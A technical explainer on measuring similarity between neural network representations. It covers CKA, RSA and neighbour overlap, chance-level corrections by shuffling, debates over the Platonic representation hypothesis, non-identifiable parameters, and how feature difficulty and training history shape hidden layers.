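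This problem affects only some embeddings. In the word-embedding model from earlier, the same list of numbers appears on both sides of the dot product, so training leaves only rotations undetermined, and rotations don't change cosines. A contrastive loss that uses cosines also rules out the rescaling, because rescaling would change the loss. Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine if it will be used later. Even then, the cosine measures the kind of similarity that training rewarded, which may not be the kind a user has in mind.

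### Three measures

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. For each of the two networks being compared, RSA measures the distance between the network's representations of every pair of inputs and ranks the pairs from closest to furthest apart. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1. It depends only on the order of the distances, so stretching a representation doesn't change the score if the order stays the same.

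Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the sizes of the similarities and not just their order. In the linear version, we subtract the average representation from every representation and compute the two matrices of dot products, K and L. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the two matrices when we treat each as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotations and changes of overall scale don't affect linear CKA, but rescaling a single coordinate, as in the film example, generally does. Other versions replace the dot product with a different kernel, commonly exp(−distance²/2σ²). When the width σ is small, only very close inputs count as similar.

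The overlap of mutual nearest neighbours is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. It ignores how far away those neighbours are and how each network arranges the other inputs.

The table shows the measures for networks A and B and for an invented pair of networks. The first network in the invented pair places six photographs along a line, with cats at 0 and 1, dogs at 10 and 11, and trucks at 30 and 31. The second swaps the positions of the dogs and trucks.

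| Measure | Networks A and B | Dogs and trucks swapped |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.87 | 0.04 |
| Linear CKA | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Overlap of one nearest neighbour | 0 | 1 |

In the invented case, every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the first network places cats closer to dogs than to trucks, and the second places them closer to trucks. The networks would appear to agree completely if someone reported only the nearest-neighbour overlap, but hardly at all if they reported only CKA.

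### What chance alone produces

Two unrelated layers can easily reach a CKA of 0.4, which looks like moderate agreement. Suppose both layers have d features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and we compare them on n inputs. An input's dot product with itself is about d, and the dot product between two different inputs varies around zero with a typical size of √d.

In the numerator of CKA, the products for different inputs cancel on average. The n products on the diagonal don't cancel, because every input is similar to itself in both networks, and they add up to about nd². The sum of squares in the denominator is about nd² from the diagonal and n²d from everything else. So

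chance CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

The problem remains even when the layers are related. If half the variance of every feature comes from a signal that both networks share, the true CKA is 0.25, but the score on n inputs is about (d + 0.25n)/(n + d). The table gives both cases for 1,000 inputs.

| Width of both layers | CKA with no relationship | CKA with half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
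| 768 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

In both cases, the wider layers look more alike. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for this kind of data and a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value. Using more inputs lowers the chance level, which falls to 0.04 with 100,000 inputs, even at width 4,096.

Nearest-neighbour comparisons are much less vulnerable to chance similarity. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, the expected overlap is 10/999, or about 0.01, at any network width. RSA also has a chance level close to zero, because it excludes the comparison of each input with itself and measures correlation around the average rank.

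Real representations are not independent Gaussian features, and their chance level can be far lower. If we randomly pair the n inputs of one network with those of the other, the average linear CKA over all pairings is exactly √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1). Here D is a layer's effective number of dimensions, the square of its total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal directions. For Gaussian features of width 768 on 1,000 inputs, D is about 434. A trained layer of the same width may have most of its variance in a few directions. If its D is 20, two such layers have a chance level of 0.02. We therefore can't calculate the chance level to subtract from the width alone.

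One remedy is to leave the diagonal out of the calculation, as an "unbiased" version of CKA does. It works well but is specific to CKA.

### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. It estimates the chance level from the two networks themselves:

1. Compute the score for the true pairing, in which row i refers to the same input in both networks.
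2. Shuffle the rows of the second network and compute the score again. This leaves the geometry of each network intact but destroys the connection between them.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times, and sort all 201 scores, including the true one.
4. Take as the threshold the 191st score from the bottom, which only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. If the true score s is above the threshold t, report (s − t)/(1 − t). Otherwise report zero.

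A perfect match still scores 1 after the correction. For the layers of width 4,096 that share half their variance, the threshold is just above 0.80, so the corrected score is close to (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25, which is the true value. The same calculation at width 768 gives about 0.25.

The shuffles also give a p-value, equal to (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one. With 500 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

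Across all 24 ways of pairing the inputs for networks A and B, the average CKA is 0.48, and the true pairing has the lowest score, 0.04. But with only four inputs, several pairings always give the same score, and no result could be significant.

Comparing whole networks adds another source of error because researchers seldom know which layers should correspond. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 pairs of layers, and the highest of 384 chance scores is usually well above the average. Deeper networks therefore seem more alike, since there are more pairs to search.

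To correct for the search, one has to repeat it inside every shuffle. The same shuffle applies to all layers of the second network, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and separate shuffles would destroy that resemblance. For each shuffle, one computes all 384 scores and keeps the highest. One then compares the true best score with these shuffled best scores. In a test with random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum gave scores that still rose with the number of layers, while the full correction kept them stable.

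Shuffling is valid only if every pairing of inputs would be equally likely when the networks are unrelated. Frames from the same video violate this condition because they resemble each other in almost any network. The shuffles then have to keep each group together, for example by exchanging whole videos.

### Symmetric inputs can hide a match

Shuffling guards against mistaking chance for similarity. The opposite error is also possible, because two networks can perform the same task equally well and still have different similarity matrices. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) trace one cause of such differences to symmetries in the inputs.

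The simplest example has four ReLU units that represent a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90° apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The task does not determine where on the circle the first preferred direction should be.

| Preferred directions | Representation of 0° | Representation of 90° | Dot product |
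|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

In both cases, a linear output layer can recover the direction exactly. On the four inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the CKA between the two versions is 0.82. The shuffle correction reduces this score to zero, because the first version treats all four inputs as equally dissimilar and every shuffle therefore also gives 0.82. Testing only these four directions exaggerates the effect.

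CKA ignores rotations of the representations, but it detects when all the preferred directions rotate together. This is because the ReLU cuts off negative values, so the representations don't simply rotate with the preferred directions. The effect on similarity shrinks when many units cover the circle evenly. As the preferred directions turn, the similarity of two inputs 90° apart varies by 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training does not always spread the units out. In some runs with 15 units, noisy gradient descent lined them all up along four directions, and a penalty on activations had a similar effect by leaving only four active.

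Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Two networks had lower CKA the further apart their offsets were (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's offset had no clear relation to how well it reproduced the images. The networks are equivalent only for tasks in which all orientations matter equally. If upright characters mean something different from sideways ones, the offset can affect performance, so a measure that detects it is useful.

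### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if they have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph and its caption both come from the same scene, so a network trained on either might learn to represent that scene.

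They gave several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because each task adds constraints. Larger networks are better able to find a good representation if one exists. If training favours simple functions, networks that fit the same facts should tend towards the same simple solution. They also argued that some contrastive methods learn how often events occur together, which is one way images and text could lead to the same similarities.

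None of these reasons guarantees convergence. The first depends on the networks' tasks overlapping. The earlier example of pairing pictures by shape or colour shows that different signals can lead to opposite representations.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence was that language models that predict text better share more nearest neighbours with image models. Even the best pairs shared only about 16% of their neighbours, which is well above the 1% expected by chance but far from a common representation. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" when they used CKA.

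### The Aristotelian version

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the shuffling correction. Using 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia, they compared 12 language models with 17 image models, for a total of 204 network pairs. For each network pair, they took the best match over all layers. The table shows how strongly the scores correlate with the language models' capability. They computed Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one representation fits the other after the best possible rotation, for 48 of the network pairs.

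| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent convergence in global measures largely disappears, but that networks increasingly place the same inputs near each other. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that arrange all inputs the same way must also give each input the same neighbours.

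The correction lowers the CKA scores considerably, but all 204 pairs remain significantly above chance on linear CKA as well as on the neighbour-based measure, so image and language models do share some global structure. How much of the trend with capability disappears depends on the measure. On one, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.45, while the unbiased version shows no trend.

The correction makes little difference to neighbour overlap because the overlap expected by chance was already low. As models became more capable, overlap increased mostly among the closest neighbours. With 100 neighbours, it levelled off for the larger models. Video models gave a similar result, except that small video models agreed weakly with every language model, however capable.

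Gröger and colleagues also argue that the networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is a version of CKA with a very narrow kernel, of width 0.1. Its raw scores were near 1, but correction reduced them to about zero for most pairs of networks. The raw scores were high because, with such a kernel, almost every input is similar only to itself in any network. For the same reason, the test is not very informative. Two inputs 0.5 apart have a similarity of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, so the result depends almost entirely on the few closest pairs of inputs.

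### Shared links across the whole set

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on the sizes of the similarities. Either difference could explain the different results.

One measure compares two networks across the whole set of inputs without comparing the distances themselves. For each network, it links the two closest inputs, then repeatedly adds the shortest link between two unconnected groups until all the inputs are connected. The resulting minimum spanning tree has n − 1 links for n inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. For unrelated networks, it averages 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

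On the same 204 pairs, with the same correction, this score also generally rose with model capability, and every pair scored significantly above chance. The ranking of pairs was almost the same as with neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

They then tested distances more directly than a narrow kernel does. Each shared neighbour or link received a weight of

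exp(−|log(distance in network 1 / distance in network 2)| / τ)

after they had put the distances in both networks on a common scale. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The trend with capability also weakened as τ fell, for both neighbours and trees. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the distances of shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20 per cent. So distances agree to some extent across networks, but most distances are similar anyway in spaces with many dimensions, so even a 10 to 20 per cent difference may not be a close match.

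You and colleagues are right that the earlier comparison mixed two questions, and their distance test supports the view that networks converge less on exact distances than on which inputs are neighbours. Their evidence for shared global structure is weaker, because the tree partly measures local structure. When all distances differ, the tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour. Two inputs can share such a link, so there are at least n/2 of them, more than half of the tree's n − 1 links. Networks that agree on nearest neighbours must therefore have similar trees.

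The photographs of cats, dogs and trucks show how this can mislead. Each tree has five links, and the two trees share the three that join photographs of the same kind. Their overlap is 0.6, compared with a chance level of 0.33, even though dogs are closer to cats in one network and trucks are closer to cats in the other. A score based only on the links between different kinds would be zero.

The two papers therefore agree on most of the evidence. Both find that more capable models share more neighbours, and that the increase is weaker when distances have to match closely. They disagree about whether the broad arrangement of the inputs also converges, for example whether more capable networks more consistently place animals as a whole further from vehicles than from plants. One could test this by counting only the links between groups, or by using RSA, which ranks all distances and has a chance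 level near zero. Gröger and colleagues include RSA in their tests on random data but not in their comparison with model capability.

Some evidence for a shared broad arrangement comes from brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) learned a separate representation for each person from photographs that only that person had seen, then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's representation into another's. They matched groups of photographs by their similarities to other groups, without using any photograph that both people had seen.

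They then tested the rotations on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. For 78 per cent of one person's responses, the closest response from the other person was to the same photograph, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. A rotation preserves all distances, so this would be hard to achieve if people arranged the photographs very differently overall. But the distances did not match exactly (their correlation was 0.63). Human brains also have far more in common with each other than an image model has with a language model.

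### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why networks might agree on neighbours but not on distances. In their model, each input has a few attributes, such as being furry or outdoors, and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. The attributes are the same for every network, but the directions and weights depend on the network, and imperfect training adds noise.

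Suppose a cat is an animal, furry and indoors, a dog is an animal, furry and outdoors, and a truck is a vehicle, made of metal and outdoors. If the attributes' directions are perpendicular and have equal weight, the dog has a cosine of 0.67 with the cat and 0.33 with the truck. In a network that gives "outdoors" a weight of 1.3, the cosines are 0.60 and 0.46, so the dog is still closer to the cat. If the weight exceeds about 1.56, the dog is closer to the truck. The explanation works only if networks do not weight the attributes too differently.

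To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The resulting lists of active directions were often more alike across image and text models than the original representations. This is consistent with the idea but does not prove it, since discarding small details could make representations look more alike even if the idea is wrong.

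They also dispute the explanation of why wide layers score higher. In a wide layer, the directions for different attributes can be closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between them and makes the shared attributes show up more clearly. If so, some of the extra similarity would be real. They found that the learned directions were closer to perpendicular in wider layers, while the original representations were not. They argue that calculations with independent random features may not apply to trained networks.

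This is a good objection to using d/(n + d) for trained networks, but the shuffling correction doesn't rely on that formula. It uses each network's own representations, whatever their structure. In two families of image models, Gröger and colleagues found that the threshold from shuffling rose with width, with a correlation of 0.88, so chance similarity grows with width in at least some trained networks. The clearer attribute directions could still add real similarity.

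### Noise and sample size

If noise in training makes networks differ, they should agree more about things that appear often in their training data. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with common English words and found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on frequent words. The pattern was consistent with noise proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, the same way the error of an average depends on the number of samples. A word that is four times as common would then have half as much noise in its representation.

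Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied the effect of noise in a case they could solve. Two identical two-layer linear networks learn the same target from separate noisy samples. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the target's weights divided by the variance of the noise. With more examples than dimensions, the correlation between the input directions that the two networks learn is

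ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1))

With fewer examples than dimensions, it is αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)).

| Examples per input dimension | Correlation, S = 1 | Correlation, S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The networks always become more alike with less noise, but not always with more data. The correlation falls to zero when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, because each network then has just enough freedom to fit every example and can do so only by also fitting the noise, which differs between networks.

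Umar and Laio compared hidden layers by finding an input's nearest neighbour in one network and checking where that neighbour ranked by distance from the same input in the other. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with some labels replaced at random. Again the networks agreed more when fewer labels were random, and they agreed least near the point where they could only just fit the training data.

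This weakens the inference that networks that agree more are better. In the linear case with more examples than dimensions, networks trained with different amounts of noise had the same test error but agreed to different degrees. With few examples, the networks that agreed more had higher error. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that better networks agree more, and in the comparisons of image and language models they did. But more capable models are usually larger and trained on more and better data, so the trend could come from less noise in training rather than a more accurate representation of the world. Umar and Laio compared only networks trained on the same kind of data, so it remains unclear how much of the agreement between image and language models can be explained by noise.

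## Why the same behaviour can come from different parameters

Networks A and B both answer the four XOR cases correctly, but their hidden layers group the inputs in opposite ways.

| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

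Each network merges the pair of inputs that the other keeps apart.

The two networks compute XOR using different definitions of it. A has one hidden unit that responds when at least one input is on and another that responds when both are on, and it outputs 1 when only the "at least one" unit is active. B has one hidden unit that responds when only the first input is on and another that responds when only the second is on, and it outputs 1 when either unit is active. When a single input is on, A's hidden layer doesn't record which one, and when the inputs are equal, B's doesn't record whether they are on or off, so neither hidden layer can be calculated from the other.

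Parameters or representations are identifiable if behaviour or data determine them uniquely, up to harmless relabelling such as renumbering the units. The four XOR cases don't identify the hidden layer, or even the function, since A and B give different outputs at (2, 0). Parameters can remain undetermined even when we know the output for every possible input.

### Changes that preserve every output

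The simplest way to change a network's parameters without changing its behaviour is to reorder the units of a layer, moving each unit's weights along with it. The next layer then adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, all of which give the same dot products and distances between the layer's activations for any two inputs.

Rescaling a ReLU unit also preserves the function but can change the similarities. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α. In network A, tripling the input side of the second unit gives

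h2 = ReLU(3x1 + 3x2 − 3), y = h1 − (2/3)h2

The output is the same for every input, but the representation of (1, 1) moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3). Its cosine similarity with the representation of (0, 1) falls from 0.89 to 0.55, and the distance between the two representations grows from 1.41 to 3.16.

Linear networks allow much more. Without a nonlinear step between two layers, we can insert any invertible matrix Q and cancel it in the next layer:

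W2W1 = (W2Q⁻¹)(QW1)

The hidden representation h becomes Qh, and the dot product of two representations becomes hᵀQᵀQh′. If Q is a rotation or reflection, QᵀQ is the identity and the dot products stay the same. Any other Q can change the angles between the axes of the hidden space or stretch it, as in the earlier film recommender example, where Q stretched one coordinate. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so applying Q before the ReLU is equivalent to applying it after only if Q reorders the units, rescales them by positive factors, or does both.

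### Four classes of optimal solution

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. They worked out every setting of the weights that minimises the mean squared error on the training data, then asked which of these solutions determine the similarities in the hidden layer. Their analysis assumes only that the hidden layer is wide enough not to be a bottleneck, and it does not depend on how training reaches a solution.

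A small case shows the kind of freedom they found. A network with two hidden units has to return x1 + x2, and its training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. All three of these networks do this perfectly:

| Network | Hidden point for (1, 0) | Hidden point for (0, 1) | Output weights | Cosine of the two inputs | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | (0.84, 0) | (0.84, 0) | (1.19, 0) | 1 | 2.83 |
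| Copied | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Spread | (1, 5) | (1, −5) | (1, 0) | −0.92 | 53 |

The three networks compute x1 + x2 for every input, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But their internal representations of the two inputs are identical in the first network, unrelated in the second and nearly opposite in the third. The spread network computes a large second coordinate that does not affect its output.

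Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution by what the weights minimise besides the training error. In the table, W1 and W2 are the two weight matrices, X contains the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

| Class | Also minimises | Do the data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | nothing | No |
| Least-squares solution | ‖W2W1‖², the size of the overall function | No |
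| Minimum representation-norm solution | ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖², the hidden activations and output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖², all the weights | Yes |

All three small networks are least-squares solutions because they compute the same overall function. Only the merged network also belongs to the last two classes. Its similarity matrix reflects the task, in which both inputs have the same answer. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, and call those that depend on the particular choice of weights task-agnostic.

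To show how little the first two classes constrain the hidden layer, they used a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden-layer points, plotted on a plane, form the shape of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix has a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy. Someone who found this structure in a trained network could easily mistake it for something the network had learned about the items.

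In the last two classes, the hidden points can still rotate or reflect together, so their coordinates look arbitrary. All solutions within a class have the same similarity matrix, but the matrix generally differs between the two classes. Suppose two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), have a cosine of 0.8, and their targets, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. Although both networks compute the same function, the hidden cosine is 0 in the minimum representation-norm solution, which reflects the targets alone, and 0.5 in the minimum weight-norm solution, which reflects a mixture of inputs and targets.

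### Which kinds of noise matter

If a network can solve its task with an unrelated pattern in its hidden layer, such as an elephant, then solving the task doesn't explain why a network would learn task-specific representations. Better performance on new data doesn't explain it either, because in this setting the error on a second dataset depends only on the product of the weight matrices, W2W1, and many different hidden layers are compatible with the same product.

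Robustness to input noise doesn't distinguish the three small networks either, because the noise reaches the output through the same product in each. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to each input, the expected squared error is 2σ² for all three. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to input noise are exactly the least-squares solutions, which include task-agnostic ones.

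Noise in the parameters has a different effect because it enters between the layers. The effect of an error in an output weight is proportional to the hidden activation that the weight multiplies, and the effect of an error in an input weight is proportional to the output weight that follows, so large activations and large output weights amplify the noise. If the noise in each layer is scaled conveniently, the extra error is proportional to ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖², apart from a constant. This sum is 2.83 for the merged network, 4 for the copied network and 53 for the spread network, the same as each network's sum of squared weights.

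The solutions most robust to parameter noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions, and the task determines their similarity matrix. Two linear networks selected for this robustness on the same data must therefore represent the same inputs as similar, but networks selected only for accuracy, even on new data, may differ.

### What carries over to ReLU networks

No one has a complete description of the optimal solutions of ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues tested particular cases. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, showed two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before, but it might classify other images differently.

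For a stricter test, they made four kinds of change to trained networks that preserve the outputs exactly, and repeated it for eight random starts:

- They rescaled hidden units as in the example with network A.
- They added nuisance units, which have arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of each copy.
- They changed the input weights in directions that never occur in the training data, such as weights from pixels that are always black.

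Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Input noise raised it only in the networks with changed weights in the unused input directions. Parameter noise raised it more in the networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicated units than in the originals, but the increase was smallest with duplicated units because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

This result agrees with the linear theory but is weaker than the theorem, because it shows only that the trained networks are more robust than these altered versions. Another network with different similarities might be just as robust.

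The XOR example suggests that parameter noise can also distinguish between solutions that use different nonlinear methods. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all nine parameters, the average squared error over the four inputs is about 0.00096 for network A and 0.00038 for network B. Choosing the best scale for each unit lowers these errors to 0.00066 and 0.00032. Robustness to parameter noise would therefore favour B, whose hidden units respond differently to (0, 1) and (1, 0).

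### When an easy feature dominates the hidden layer

Ordinary training, not just deliberate alteration, produces hidden layers whose most prominent structure is a poor guide to what the network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. The networks had a separate output for each feature, and after training they computed both perfectly on held-out data.

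The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value. In one such network, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

When the researchers shifted the hidden activations along the direction associated with either feature, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift. The hard feature's small share therefore does not mean that the network barely uses it. The output layer can make up for a weak signal by giving it larger weights.

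Similarity measures give most weight to the strongest signal. Suppose one network represents an input as (3.16e, h), where e and h are each 1 or −1, with e set by the easy feature and h by the hard one. The easy feature then has ten times the variance of the hard one. A second network represents the input as e alone, and a third represents it as h alone. If the features are independent and balanced, the linear CKA of the first network is 0.995 with the second and 0.10 with the third. By this measure, the first network seems to compute almost nothing but the easy feature, though it can do everything the third one does.

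RSA gave similar results on real networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look very similar to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Using cosine distances instead of ordinary distances did not solve the problem.

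Methods that find the main directions of variation have the same weakness. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much variance they account for. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its outputs for the hard one were no better than chance. It needed at least four directions to output the hard feature. Ignoring variance altogether would create the opposite problem, because most directions in the layer have no effect on the outputs, and they would count as much as the two that do.

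Two causes explain much of the imbalance. One is that networks usually learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other cause is that a hard feature can be represented in several ways, as networks A and B illustrate for XOR. A network may spread its computation over several intermediate patterns, none of which matches the final answer. Training on the hard feature first and also counting all patterns of its four inputs eliminated the gap.

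The bias also depends on things unrelated to a feature's role. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output tended to take up more variance in the layer before the answer. The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard one. In one experiment with images of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they had learned colour first. So a user can't correct for the bias by assuming that hard features are always underrepresented.

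### The same picture from different insides

Networks that behave the same way can also differ in how well their hidden layers are organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture, which shows its output for every input it was meant for. Each hidden unit's activations across the pixels also form a picture, so the whole computation is visible.

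One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that generated them. Over many generations, users bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures are practically identical.

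In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing certain individual weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes an eye, but changing a single weight in the trained network distorts the picture with no recognisable pattern. The researchers call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, meaning the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. They call the second kind fractured and entangled.

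Because Q can be chosen freely, an orderly representation could look disordered if its units do not line up with the meaningful directions, but Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the disorder in the trained network. The network still looked disordered when they viewed its layers along their principal components. When they changed the weights along random directions instead of one at a time, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though these tests do not exclude every possible change of coordinates.

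The way a network organises its computation affects what happens in further training, even when two networks compute the same function everywhere. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates this with y = |x|. Two networks each have two hidden layers of two ReLU units without biases, and both compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in the first layer. In the unified version, one second-layer unit adds these two values, the output copies that unit, and the other unit is unused. In the fractured version, each second-layer unit copies one of the values and the output adds them.

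For both networks, the tangent kernel between the input 1 and itself is 3. Between 1 and −1, it is 1 in the unified network and 0 in the fractured one. A small training step on the input 1 that raises its output by 0.03 therefore also raises the output for −1 by 0.01 in the unified network, but leaves it unchanged in the fractured one. The unified network's linked change helps if both outputs should change together and hurts if only the output for 1 should change.

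Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks to change the slope of one half of a symmetric function slightly and then change it back. On the other half, networks with a unified structure built by hand stayed substantially closer to the original function than networks trained from scratch. Experiments with Picbreeder images gave a similar result. The advantage depended on the change fitting the existing structure. If the new slope was too different from the old one, gradient descent broke the symmetry in the unified networks too.

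### What the skulls do and do not show about large models

The skull comparison proves that networks can give identical outputs on every relevant input and still be organised very differently inside. It does not show how common fractured representations are in large models. Each small network learned a single picture, which people had bred because they found it interesting. A language model learns from vast numbers of examples that share the same regularities, which could favour a shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that modern architectures, regularisation or grokking might also reduce fracturing.

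Gradient descent may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people guiding it. The resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at a target matters more than the choice of algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with models that evaluate images. The network behind one of the resulting skulls was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes.

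For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. In three attempts at each sum, OpenAI's GPT-3 always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly, but always wrongly gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, also in three attempts at each task, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed to replace words at the same positions in a sentence.

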